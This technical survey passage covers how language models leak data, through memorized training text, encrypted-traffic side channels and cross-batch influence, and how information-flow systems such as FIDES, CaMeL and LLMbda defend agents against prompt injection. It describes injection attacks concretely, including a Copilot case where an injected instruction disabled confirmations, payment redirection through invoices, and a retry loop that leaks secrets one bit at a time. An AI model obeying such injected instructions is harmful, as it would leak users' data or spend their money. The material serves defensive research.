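The second error is easy to control. For an attacker who gains 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise, their bound implies that with 10,000 new samples, the measured success rate has less than a 0.1% chance of being off by more than two percentage points. The first error shrinks with more training data, but it is hard to tell how much remains.

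### Memorization in language models

Memorization tests, such as Google's test of VaultGemma, usually check whether a model continues a training passage correctly. But a model may do this without having memorized the passage if the text is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training passages with similar passages that the model cannot have seen.

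One test of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and always chose the most likely next token. It reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of the training passages and an estimated 1.8% of unseen passages. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore due to the text being predictable. When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens instead of 10, the rates were 0.74% for training passages and 0.04% for unseen ones.

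We can treat these numbers as a channel where the secret is whether a passage was in the training data and the observation is whether the model reproduces it. The 10-token test has a capacity of just 1.06 because most passages produce no match, whether or not the model trained on them. But if a passage was equally likely to be a training passage or an unseen one before the test, a 10-token match makes it about four times as likely to be a training passage as an unseen one. A 50-token match makes it about 18 times as likely, even though the capacity falls to 1.007.

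An observer who can see token probabilities learns more than one who sees only text. For each passage, Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would generate the actual next 50 tokens, and set a threshold that only about 0.1% of unseen passages exceed. After subtracting these false positives, they found memorization in 2.6% of the training passages, compared with 0.7% when they used only the generated text.

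For whole books, the threshold comes from a later book by the same author. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost none of *Killer Instinct*. Much of this text would never appear in practice. A passage with probability 10⁻²¹ takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95% confidence. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

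Counting only exact copies misses some leakage. If up to five tokens may differ, the extractable share of the same book rises to 18.7%. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports a passage that the model has zero probability of copying exactly but at least a 0.86 probability of copying within five token edits. A filter that blocks only exact copies would not stop such near-copies.

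### Packet sizes and response times

A user's prompt can leak to someone who sees only encrypted network traffic, because encryption hides the content of the traffic but usually not its length or timing. If a service sends its reply one token at a time, the size of each packet reveals the length of each token. The total response time indicates the length of the reply, which can reveal the target language of a translation.

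In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used this traffic to detect whether a user was asking about the legality of money laundering. They collected encrypted replies from 28 models to 100 versions of the question and to more than 11,000 unrelated questions. The table gives one classifier's results for five of the models. The score is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, averaged over all detection rates. Random guessing would score about 50%.

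| Model | Packet sizes only | Times only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (hosted by OpenAI) | 98.3% | 75.4% | 98.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.3% | 81.6% | 82.4% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

A developer who tested Mistral Large only for timing leaks would have missed most of the leakage. The measured leakage also depends on the classifier. On Llama 4 Scout's packet sizes, one classifier scored 70% and another scored 97%, so a developer who used only the first would have badly underestimated the leakage.

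McDonald and Bar Or also project results for a setting where only one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic. For 17 of the models, they estimate that an eavesdropper could find 5–20% of these conversations without any false alarms. The data can't establish this, because even if none of about 11,700 unrelated questions caused a false alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in 3,900. At that rate, an eavesdropper who detected 20% of the target conversations would get about 13 false alarms for each real one. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading.

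Defences reduced the leakage but did not remove it. Adding random text to each packet lowered the score for GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service from 97.5% to 92.9%, and OpenAI and Microsoft have since adopted this measure. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate offers much stronger protection, because it makes the rows of the channel nearly identical. But it uses more bandwidth and delays the reply.

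In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on encrypted traffic. The classifiers identified which of ten models was answering 97.7% of the time, and which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent 76.7% of the time. Compared with random guessing, these are leakage factors of 9.8 (the maximum is 10) and 4.6 (the maximum is 6). For teams of agents, a classifier identified which of ten kinds of task was being done up to 90.7% of the time. The attacker in these tests knows the list of possibilities in advance, which makes guessing easier. There were also only ten prompts of each kind, so real prompts may be harder to classify.

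### Averages and the worst-off person

Suppose a model reveals for certain whether one unusual patient out of 1,000 was in its training data, but nothing about the others. If every patient had an even chance of being in the data, an attacker who guesses for all of them is right 50.05% of the time. The average leakage is a factor of 1.001, but for the unusual patient it is 2, the maximum for a yes-or-no secret. Farokhi and Kaafar acknowledge that their measure is an average and that membership attacks work better on people whose records are unlike the rest.

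*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) measures leakage separately for each passage because the overall rate can fall while some passages remain extractable.

Averaging over observations can hide just as much. Suppose a service publishes a secret bit with probability one in a million and otherwise nothing. Its Bayes capacity is 1.000001, but its ε is infinite because an observer who sees the bit knows it for certain. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) shows more generally that mutual information can approach zero while ε grows without limit.

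A developer could instead measure leakage for each person and report the highest value. To measure membership leakage this way, the developer would have to repeat a privacy audit for each person, which is impractical for a large language model. Differentially private training avoids these measurements because its bound applies to every record.

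## Noninterference for language-model agents

An agent can leak secrets that its model never memorized, because it reads private data while it works and can send messages. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent should treat as data, such as an email or a web page, and the model obeys them. The agent might then forward a confidential document, or it might do harm without leaking anything, for example by paying the attacker.

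We therefore want secrets to have no influence on what leaves the system, and untrusted text to have no influence on consequential actions. Both requirements are noninterference, with different data counted as high and low:

| Requirement | High inputs | Low inputs | Low outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | secret data | public data | whatever outsiders can see |
| Integrity | untrusted text | the user's request and other trusted data | consequential actions |

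The formula is the same in both cases. It is the hypersafety version of observational determinism, in which the low outputs must agree until the low inputs differ:

```
∀π. ∀π′. (o_π ↔ o_π′) W ¬(l_π ↔ l_π′)
```

If the model samples its replies, we compare probabilities instead, as in probabilistic noninterference. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents confidentiality and integrity as orderings of labels, with public below secret and trusted below untrusted. Data may only flow upwards. Security researchers usually call untrusted data "low integrity", which hides the symmetry, because untrusted data is at the high end of its ordering, just as secret data is.

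### Labels and checks

Information-flow control enforces such requirements within a single run by keeping track of where data came from. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies it to agents. The general method works as follows:

1. Every value gets a label when a tool reads it. A web page is untrusted and public, and a record from a company database is trusted and secret.
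2. A value computed from several others gets the join of their labels, which is the lowest label at or above all of them. Combining trusted with untrusted data gives untrusted data. If labels list the permitted readers, a text based on one document for Ana, Ben and Chen and another for Ben, Chen and Dia is only for Ben and Chen.
3. A model's reply gets the join of the labels of everything in its context, because nobody can tell which parts influenced it.
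4. The current control flow has a label too. If a program branches on a secret, everything it computes inside the branch becomes secret, since the fact that the branch ran reveals something about the condition.
5. Before each tool call, the system compares the labels with a policy. FIDES permits a consequential call only if trusted data led to it, and permits sending data only to people who may read it.

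FIDES omits step 4, which limits what it can guarantee.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails and send the summary to a manager. Once the emails are in the model's context, everything the model proposes is untrusted, so the check blocks the message even if nobody has attacked the agent. The usual remedy is the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The planning model sees only the name of a variable that holds the emails. A second model, which cannot call tools, reads the emails and writes the summary into another variable. The planner then sends the contents of that variable to the manager without reading them. An injected instruction can still corrupt the summary but cannot change its recipient.

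### The branch not taken

Labels can miss an influence if the system updates them only when an assignment runs. Consider this program, in which the secret is 0 or 1 and everything else starts out public:

```
x := 1
y := 1
if secret = 1 then x := 0
if x = 1 then y := 0
output y
```

| | secret = 1 | secret = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Line 3 | x becomes 0 and secret | skipped, so x stays 1 and public |
| Line 4 | skipped, so y stays 1 and public | y becomes 0 and stays public |
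| Output | 1, labelled public | 0, labelled public |

The output always equals the secret, yet its label is always public. When the secret is 1, line 4 does not run, so it changes neither y's value nor its label.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) traces this kind of program back to the 1970s and shows that it defeats CaMeL, an agent defence by Debenedetti and colleagues. The paper's version of the program emails an outsider if an account balance is above a threshold.

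A standard fix is to stop any program that is about to change a public variable inside a secret branch. The program above then stops at line 3 if the secret is 1 and outputs 0 otherwise. Anyone who notices whether it finished still learns the secret, but only one bit per run. That limit is useful only if nobody can repeat the run freely. CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Garby and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this loop to extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

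### What FIDES, CaMeL and LLMbda guarantee

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy treats the exact sequence of steps an agent performed as a fixed program, and requires that program to have the same effect on public data whatever the secrets are. An agent that emails one clinic if a diagnosis is positive and another if it is negative can satisfy this, because neither fixed sequence copies the diagnosis into an email, even though the choice of clinic reveals it. Untrusted text can influence actions in the same way. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a tool if an email contains the word "urgent". The email's influence leaves no trace in the data passed to the tool.

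Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy over full noninterference, which they argue would essentially forbid an agent from calling any tool with public effects once it had called one that might read secrets. Their proof assumes that the model is deterministic.

In CaMeL, a privileged model turns the user's request into a program before any untrusted data is read, and a quarantined model processes that data while the program runs. Each value carries a record of its origin and permitted recipients, and each tool has its own policy. Girrens and Wang (2026) note in *SPA* that the security of this arrangement depends on people writing every tool's policy correctly. CaMeL has no proof comparable to that of FIDES.

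LLMbda, the formal model of programs that call language models, is also a working programming language. It treats a conversation with a model as labelled data that a program can copy or clear, so a programmer can build the dual-LLM pattern or another design. If a secret being true would cause a program to add a prompt to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the program, as in the repair above.

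| System | Guarantee | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | explicit secrecy, for a fixed kind of agent loop | influence through the choice and order of tool calls |
| CaMeL | checks at tool calls, without a theorem | branches not taken, repeated retries |
| LLMbda | noninterference for every program in the language, including code that a model writes | whether a program finishes, data that a program deliberately relabels |

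### Programs that may not finish

LLMbda guarantees termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, which means that a secret may affect whether a program finishes but must not otherwise affect its public results. A program counts as unfinished if the interpreter stops it for violating a policy.

Let μ(r) and ν(r) be the probabilities of the public result r for two different secrets. If the program sometimes fails to finish, they add up to less than 1. The definition requires a common upper bound ω such that

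μ(r) ≤ ω(r) and ν(r) ≤ ω(r) for every r, and Σ ω(r) ≤ 1.

| Result | Secret 0 | Secret 1 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "no" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| does not finish | 0.2 | 0.1 | |

The upper bounds add up to 1, so these two distributions are compatible. Both could become the same distribution if the program finished more often. A program that always answers "yes" for one secret and "no" for the other produces incompatible distributions, because their upper bounds add up to 2.

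Garby and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler definition, which ignores unfinished runs and requires the same distribution among the rest, but found that it was wrong. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin and outputs the result, except that it hangs if both the coin and the secret are 1. The secret affects only whether the program finishes, but among finished runs the output is 0 half the time if the secret is 0 and always if the secret is 1, so this definition rejects the program. The common upper bound correctly accepts it, since each result needs a bound of only 0.5.

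The definition also limits leakage. The smallest possible upper bound is the larger of μ(r) and ν(r), which equals (μ(r) + ν(r) + |μ(r) − ν(r)|)/2. Adding this up over all results and requiring a total of at most 1 gives

½ Σ |μ(r) − ν(r)| ≤ the average probability of not finishing.

In the table, both sides equal 0.15. If a program finishes at least 99.9% of the time whatever the secret is, the secret can change the probability of any public result by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the program always finishes, the two distributions must be identical.

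Garby and colleagues proved in Lean that every LLMbda program satisfies the definition. The proof uses a second way of running programs, which replaces a computation with a dummy value as soon as its label becomes secret. Skipping secret computations cannot make a program hang, so each public result is at least as likely as before. The modified run also never uses the secret, so its distribution is the same for both secrets and serves as the common upper bound.

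They also proved that the interpreter, the program that calls the model, produces results with the probabilities the theory assigns. The proof assumes that the probability of a reply depends only on the conversation so far, which requires isolation inside the inference server.

### Declassification and endorsement

Useful agents have to break noninterference on purpose. They do this through declassification, which relabels secret data as public, and endorsement, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites a standard scheme that classifies declassification rules by what may be released, who may release it, and where and when. The agent runtime it describes allows each release only once, for one exact message to one recipient.

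Someone or something still has to decide whether a release is acceptable. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which intercepts every tool call that writes or shares data. A separate model call, isolated from the agent's conversation, then judges whether the text discloses a protected record. An attacker cannot persuade the agent to skip this check, but the model can judge wrongly. In tests, 0–3.3% of the protected items still leaked.

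A common way to limit endorsement is to accept only values from a short list. In FIDES, the planner can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about an email, and a policy may let the answer influence an action, because the attacker controls only one bit. With n possible answers, the attacker controls at most log₂ n bits. Even one bit may be enough for an attack if the question is whether an invoice is genuine.

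LLMbda requires a program to mark each endorsement so that a reviewer can find it. Another Lean theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data cannot weaken the protection of secrets, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs.

### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark gives agents ordinary office tasks and injects instructions into the data they read. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on it with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

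| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding data in variables recovered part of the loss on all but the travel tasks, where the checks rarely interfered with the basic agent and GPT-4o often misused the variables. Using o1, a stronger model, raised the FIDES score on the travel tasks to 68%.

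Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and compared it with CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks. They ran each task three times without attacks and also ran it with each of nine attacks.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
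| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Some of the CaMeL runs under attack did not finish. Turning on CaMeL's checks cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. Randori, with its checks always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and only two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs.

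The attack counts are little evidence of the value of the checks, because CaMeL stopped almost every attack without them. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so writing the plan before reading untrusted data is usually enough. The comparison of completed tasks is somewhat biased towards Randori, since Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies and lets the model endorse data in the plans it writes. The model practises on a simulated account, then makes these endorsements before it sees any untrusted data.

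Endorsement also made both successful attacks possible. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. Without endorsement, Randori would block both attacks, but it would also refuse to pay a genuine bill from a file.

### Permission for each action

Many agents ask a person or a program to approve each tool call separately, but a series of individually acceptable calls can still do something unacceptable. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyses an attack on GitHub Copilot, which asked for confirmation before running terminal commands but not before editing files in the user's workspace. One of those files contained a setting that could turn off all confirmations. An injected instruction made the agent change the setting and then run a command without confirmation.

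Security also depends on exactly what the user approves. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, considers an agent that needs permission for each email. If the permission covers any use of the email tool, an injected instruction can use it to send private data before the agent sends the reply that the user approved. Permission for one exact message prevents this. But if the injected message is identical to the approved one, it goes out a step early, so an attacker who can time messages learns that the private data matches the reply.

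A monitor that remembers earlier steps could catch the Copilot attack, because one run contains the whole violation. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that no such monitor can catch without false alarms. A scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers 10 o'clock. In another, the same slot is a confidential job interview and the assistant offers 11 o'clock, although the same times are free in both runs. Either offer is fine on its own, so a monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must accept both.

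Pandey and colleagues showed ten versions of this example to nine language models, three times each. When the models judged each action separately, eight never blocked anything and the ninth blocked an action in 3 of 30 cases. When they saw both runs together, eight detected the problem every time and one detected it in 17 of 30 cases. None of the six agent defences they surveyed, including FIDES and CaMeL, compares runs. A designer can avoid the problem by giving the model only the list of free times, so the reasons cannot influence what it offers.

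In 80 trials with a real agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the hidden reason did not affect the times offered, which puts the leak rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence. An early analysis showed a leak only because the program used for it counted an irrelevant word.

### Memory between conversations

If an agent has persistent memory, an attack can begin in one conversation and take effect in another. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. The instruction could change Tuesday's plan if the planning model reads the saved text. Even if the plan is correct, the agent could send the money to the attacker's account.

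To cover both dangers, a definition of noninterference has to treat all the conversations that share a memory as one run, and saved data has to keep its labels. A definition that treats each conversation as a separate run, with the saved memory as trusted input, would miss both. Girrens and Wang's SPA system shows the planning model only a description of each saved item, then restores the item's contents and original label when the plan runs.

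With SPA's label checks on, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and 0.2% succeeded on a version in which tasks extend over several requests. But the agent completed only 29.0% of the AgentDojo tasks, down from 53.0%, and 35.3% of the longer ones, down from 62.5%, mainly because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data. Paying an invoice, for instance, requires using the account number on it.

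### Comparing an agent with a reference

Dongol proposes to measure an agent against a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted text, so that nobody has to write a declassification rule for each task. An assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting violates noninterference, but so does the reference agent. If an injected instruction makes the assistant send the calendar, the attacker learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed. If it makes the assistant send a password reset code, the assistant fails, because no email would make the reference agent do that.

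The corresponding integrity requirement is that the reference could have performed the same actions with the same trusted inputs and some other untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from Bob. Obeying an injected instruction to make an extra payment to Mallory violates the requirement, because the reference pays only once. Obeying an instruction to pay Mallory instead of Bob does not, because the reference would also pay Mallory if the invoice named her as the payee. The criterion therefore measures the added danger of obeying injected instructions, and the plan itself may still be unsafe.

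These requirements have the form ∀∀∃∃, where the last two runs belong to the reference. An agent that meets the integrity requirement for a fixed reference still meets it after some of the agent's runs are removed, so a defence that only blocks behaviour cannot cause a violation.

Dongol proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that an agent meets both requirements if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, it has permanently lost every tool that an injected instruction could call. The proof assumes that each injected instruction is a single tool call. After losing these tools, an agent that needs to send a reply cannot do so. The criterion does not count this as a failure, because the reference has the same restriction.

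### Mistakes on trusted input

Noninterference limits what can influence an action, but it does not require the action to be right. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old drafts, and the model also deletes the final report, regardless of what the untrusted emails contain. Any two runs with the same trusted inputs then contain the same deletions, so integrity holds. Dongol makes the same point about an agent that always pays both Bob and Mallory, which has a bug rather than a vulnerability. Costa and colleagues note that models misread requests and make unnecessary tool calls even when all their data is trusted.

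One of their banking tests shows how this can happen with every check in place. The user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the untrusted transaction descriptions in variables, and the model did not look at them. It judged one transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because only trusted data had influenced the decision.

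## Deterministic inference and isolation between batched requests

A model server usually processes requests from many users in one batch because this uses the hardware more efficiently. As a side effect, one user's reply can depend on other users' requests in the same batch. The noninterference theorem for LLMbda assumes that this never happens.

Let F(x, s, B) be the reply to request x with seed s, the number that fixes the model's random choices, when B is the rest of the batch. With the model, hardware and software fixed, the requirement is

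∀x, s, B, B′. F(x, s, B) = F(x, s, B′)

The requirement that a reply depend only on its request and seed is a 2-safety property, because two replies to the same request with the same seed show a violation as soon as they differ in one token. It is also a form of observational determinism, in which the request and seed are low inputs, other users' requests are high inputs, and the reply is the low output.

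### Four kinds of reproducibility

People use "deterministic" for several different requirements:

| Requirement | What stays the same | What may change | What must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run determinism | request, seed, batch, hardware and software | nothing | every bit of the output |
| Batch invariance | request, seed, hardware and software | the rest of the batch | every bit of the output |
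| Reproducibility across hardware | request, seed and batch | hardware or software | every bit of the output |
| Equality of distributions | request | seed and batch | the probability of each output |

The formula above defines batch invariance. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, points out that typical servers already have run-to-run determinism. Given the same requests in the same batches, they produce the same replies. But a user controls only one request, and the rest of the batch varies with the load, so the replies the user sees still vary.

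Batch invariance implies equality of distributions, because if every seed gives the same reply in both batches, each reply is equally likely in both. The converse is false. Suppose the seed is a uniformly random bit, and a model outputs that bit when the request runs alone but the opposite bit when the request shares a batch. The output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but every seed gives a different output when the request shares a batch than when it runs alone.

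Ordinary servers don't keep a prompt's output distribution the same across batches either. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) batched the same prompts with different requests and found that token probabilities shifted, mostly those between 0.1 and 0.9. Batching therefore also affects randomly sampled replies.

### Why the batch size matters

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. A double-precision number holds about 16 significant digits, and near 10¹⁶ neighbouring numbers are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 10¹⁶ therefore gives 10¹⁶ again:

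```
(10^16 + 1) - 10^16 = 0
(10^16 - 10^16) + 1 = 1
```

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the varying replies to changes in batch size. The GPU's programs, called kernels, divide up the work differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order in which they add up results. Many people had blamed the GPU's parallel processors, which can finish in an unpredictable order, but the operations that produce a reply do not normally add up results in order of arrival.

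Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a row of four numbers and two processors. If the row is alone, each processor adds two of the numbers, and the kernel then combines the two results. If there are four rows, there is enough work for each processor to add up whole rows from left to right. Suppose the numbers are 10¹⁶, 1, −10¹⁶ and 1. The row's sum is 0 when it is alone and 1 when it has company. (The exact answer is 2.)

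Batching usually causes only tiny numerical differences inside a language model, and these change the text only when the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model's choices when it processed the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The top choice changed in 62 of 32,640 steps, all of them among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading scores differed by less than 0.05.

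One different token can change the rest of a reply. Thinking Machines Lab asked a model 1,000 times to write about Richard Feynman, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, in describing where Feynman was born, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

Average accuracy can hide the effect of server load on a model's outputs. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text changed for 790 problems and the final answer for 33, but overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

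### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab's solution is batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Three operations need new kernels: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, which combines information from earlier tokens. Attention is the hardest because the server may process a long text in one go or in pieces. The new attention kernel always cuts the text into blocks of a fixed size, with any remainder in a smaller last block, so a text of 1,000 tokens becomes three blocks of 256 tokens and one of 232. Choosing the number of blocks according to the available processors would change the order of addition.

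With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In another test, they increased the time to generate 1,000 replies from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar mode in SGLang, a widely used serving program. The mode also accepts a seed for each request, which makes random replies repeatable. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

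Even with batch-invariant kernels, a request's output can depend on the rest of the batch if the server chooses kernels according to the batch. Existing deterministic modes prevent this by allowing only one slow but safe kernel for each operation. Xin and colleagues instead treat kernel choice as an information-flow problem. Their system, Detent, analyses the program that chooses the kernels and finds the smallest set of values to fix so that the batch cannot affect the choice. For one 70-billion-parameter model, the program that chooses attention kernels has 8,076 intermediate values, and fixing three of them is enough.

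Detent took 1.04–1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another common serving program. Detent's speed depends on tuning it for the expected traffic. In the worst case measured, it took 4.17 times as long on long documents with settings tuned for short chats as with the right settings.

Even in SGLang's deterministic mode, replies with a fixed seed changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

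### Keeping the batch the same size

Many fast kernels are position-invariant but not batch-invariant. Position invariance means that a request gets the same result in any position as long as the batch size stays the same. If F_n is a position-invariant kernel for a batch X of n requests and P is any reordering of them, then F_n(PX) = P F_n(X).

CoRun uses this property by processing each prompt alone and then generating replies in batches of exactly 256, with dummy entries filling any empty places. Zhao and colleagues prove isolation by comparing two executions of the same request with different companions. Both start generating from the same state because the prompt was processed alone. If the states match before a token, the fixed batch size and position invariance guarantee the same token probabilities. The random numbers are tied to the request, not to its place in the batch, so both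 executions choose the same token and their states match again.

In the paper's tests, CoRun had 15–324% higher throughput than batch-invariant kernels. However, it is wasteful when few requests are active. With only one active request, it was slower than batch-invariant kernels when the batch had more than 64 places.

### Checking tokens and rolling back

With batch-invariant kernels, one request that needs determinism slows down every other request in its batch. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured this with an eight-billion-parameter model:

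| Requests | Method | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ordinary | standard kernels | 845 |
| 11 ordinary | standard kernels | 931 |
| 10 ordinary, 1 deterministic | batch-invariant kernels | about 415 |
| 10 ordinary, 1 deterministic | LLM-42 | 911 |

LLM-42 generates tokens with the fast kernels, then checks them only for requests that ask for determinism. Suppose the server has one confirmed token and generates three more. A verification pass feeds all four back into the model and calculates which token should follow each. This pass always handles the same number of tokens, so it always adds numbers in the same order.

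If the pass confirms all three new tokens, the server releases them, along with a fourth that the pass calculated. If the pass calculates a different second token, the server keeps the first, replaces the second and discards the third. It also replaces the stored intermediate results, because these could contain rounding differences that affect later tokens. Every pass confirms at least one new token, so generation always advances.

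Checking more tokens at once takes less work per token but wastes more work after a disagreement. The server had to regenerate about 7% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46% when it checked 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together.

Xin and colleagues compared LLM-42 with Detent on chat traffic. Even when only 2% of requests needed determinism, LLM-42's median response time was 15–20% longer than Detent's, although Detent made every reply deterministic. For long documents without a deadline, LLM-42 had up to 2.6% higher throughput than Detent when at most 20% of requests needed determinism.

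### Training a model to have fewer near-ties

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model instead of the server. They added a penalty to training whenever the gap between the two highest scores, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, was smaller than a margin m:

loss = usual loss + λ · max(0, m − (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))

They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured rounding effect, because rounding might lower the leading score and raise the runner-up's score by the same amount. On mathematics problems, the number of changed tokens fell by 35%, and the share of replies that differed between batch sizes fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3–2.9 percentage points.

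The models still violate batch invariance, because a single changed token is a violation. Training made near-ties rarer but did not reduce the largest rounding effect, so the remaining near-ties were as vulnerable to rounding as before.

Their measurements also show how a test can miss the problem. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 disturbed about 54% of steps, while a batch of 32 disturbed none. With 512 tokens, no batch size they tried had any effect, so a developer who tested only that length would wrongly conclude that the model was batch-invariant.

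### Image models

The same problem affects image generators, sometimes much more visibly. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested six models with fixed prompts and seeds. An exact repeat of a run always produced a bit-identical image, but generating an image in a batch changed it in nearly every case.

Batching changed some images too little to notice and turned others into a different picture. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, one model's batched images scored 0.23 against those it generated without batching. Another model's images were unaffected by batching in two number formats but changed visibly in a third, 8-bit floating point. Most of the changed images were as good as the originals, though some with digits or counters were clearly worse.

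Moving one model to a different type of GPU changed its images about as much as batching did. Batch invariance would not prevent this, and neither Detent nor CoRun offers any guarantee across hardware types. Conde and colleagues knew of no deterministic serving method evaluated for image generators.

### Isolation between users

Rounding lets other users affect a reply only slightly, and only through the size and shape of the batch. Some model designs also let the content of one request affect another. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Under expert-choice routing, each expert processes a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch, those with the highest scores for that expert.

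Suppose an expert has room for two tokens and yours has a score of 0.6. The expert processes your token if the other two score 0.5 and 0.3, but not if they score 0.9 and 0.8, in which case your reply may change. If it does, the reply carries information about what other people wrote. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov et al., 2025) cites earlier research showing that user data can leak this way.

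Isolation between the users in a batch can be defined as noninterference, and a checker can prove it from the graph of a model's operations. The checker numbers the users and labels each value with the lowest and highest numbers of the users who might have influenced it. Values from user 2 start with the label (2, 2). Adding a value from user 2 to a value from user 5 gives a result labeled (2, 5), and later operations can only widen that range. Model weights have a neutral label. A model passes if every part of the output for user 2 has the label (2, 2), and likewise for the other users.

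Two numbers are enough because the checker only has to detect whether more than one user is involved. It examines the whole graph before deployment and accounts for influence through control decisions, so it avoids the weakness of labels that a system updates during a run. It can still reject a safe model, because a label shows only that influence is possible.

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from the public repository Hugging Face. It proved 361 safe and found leaks in 269. The other 1,050 got neither verdict, probably because many either did not use batching or contained unsupported operations. Each proof covers only one set of input sizes, so an operator has to check every size in use.

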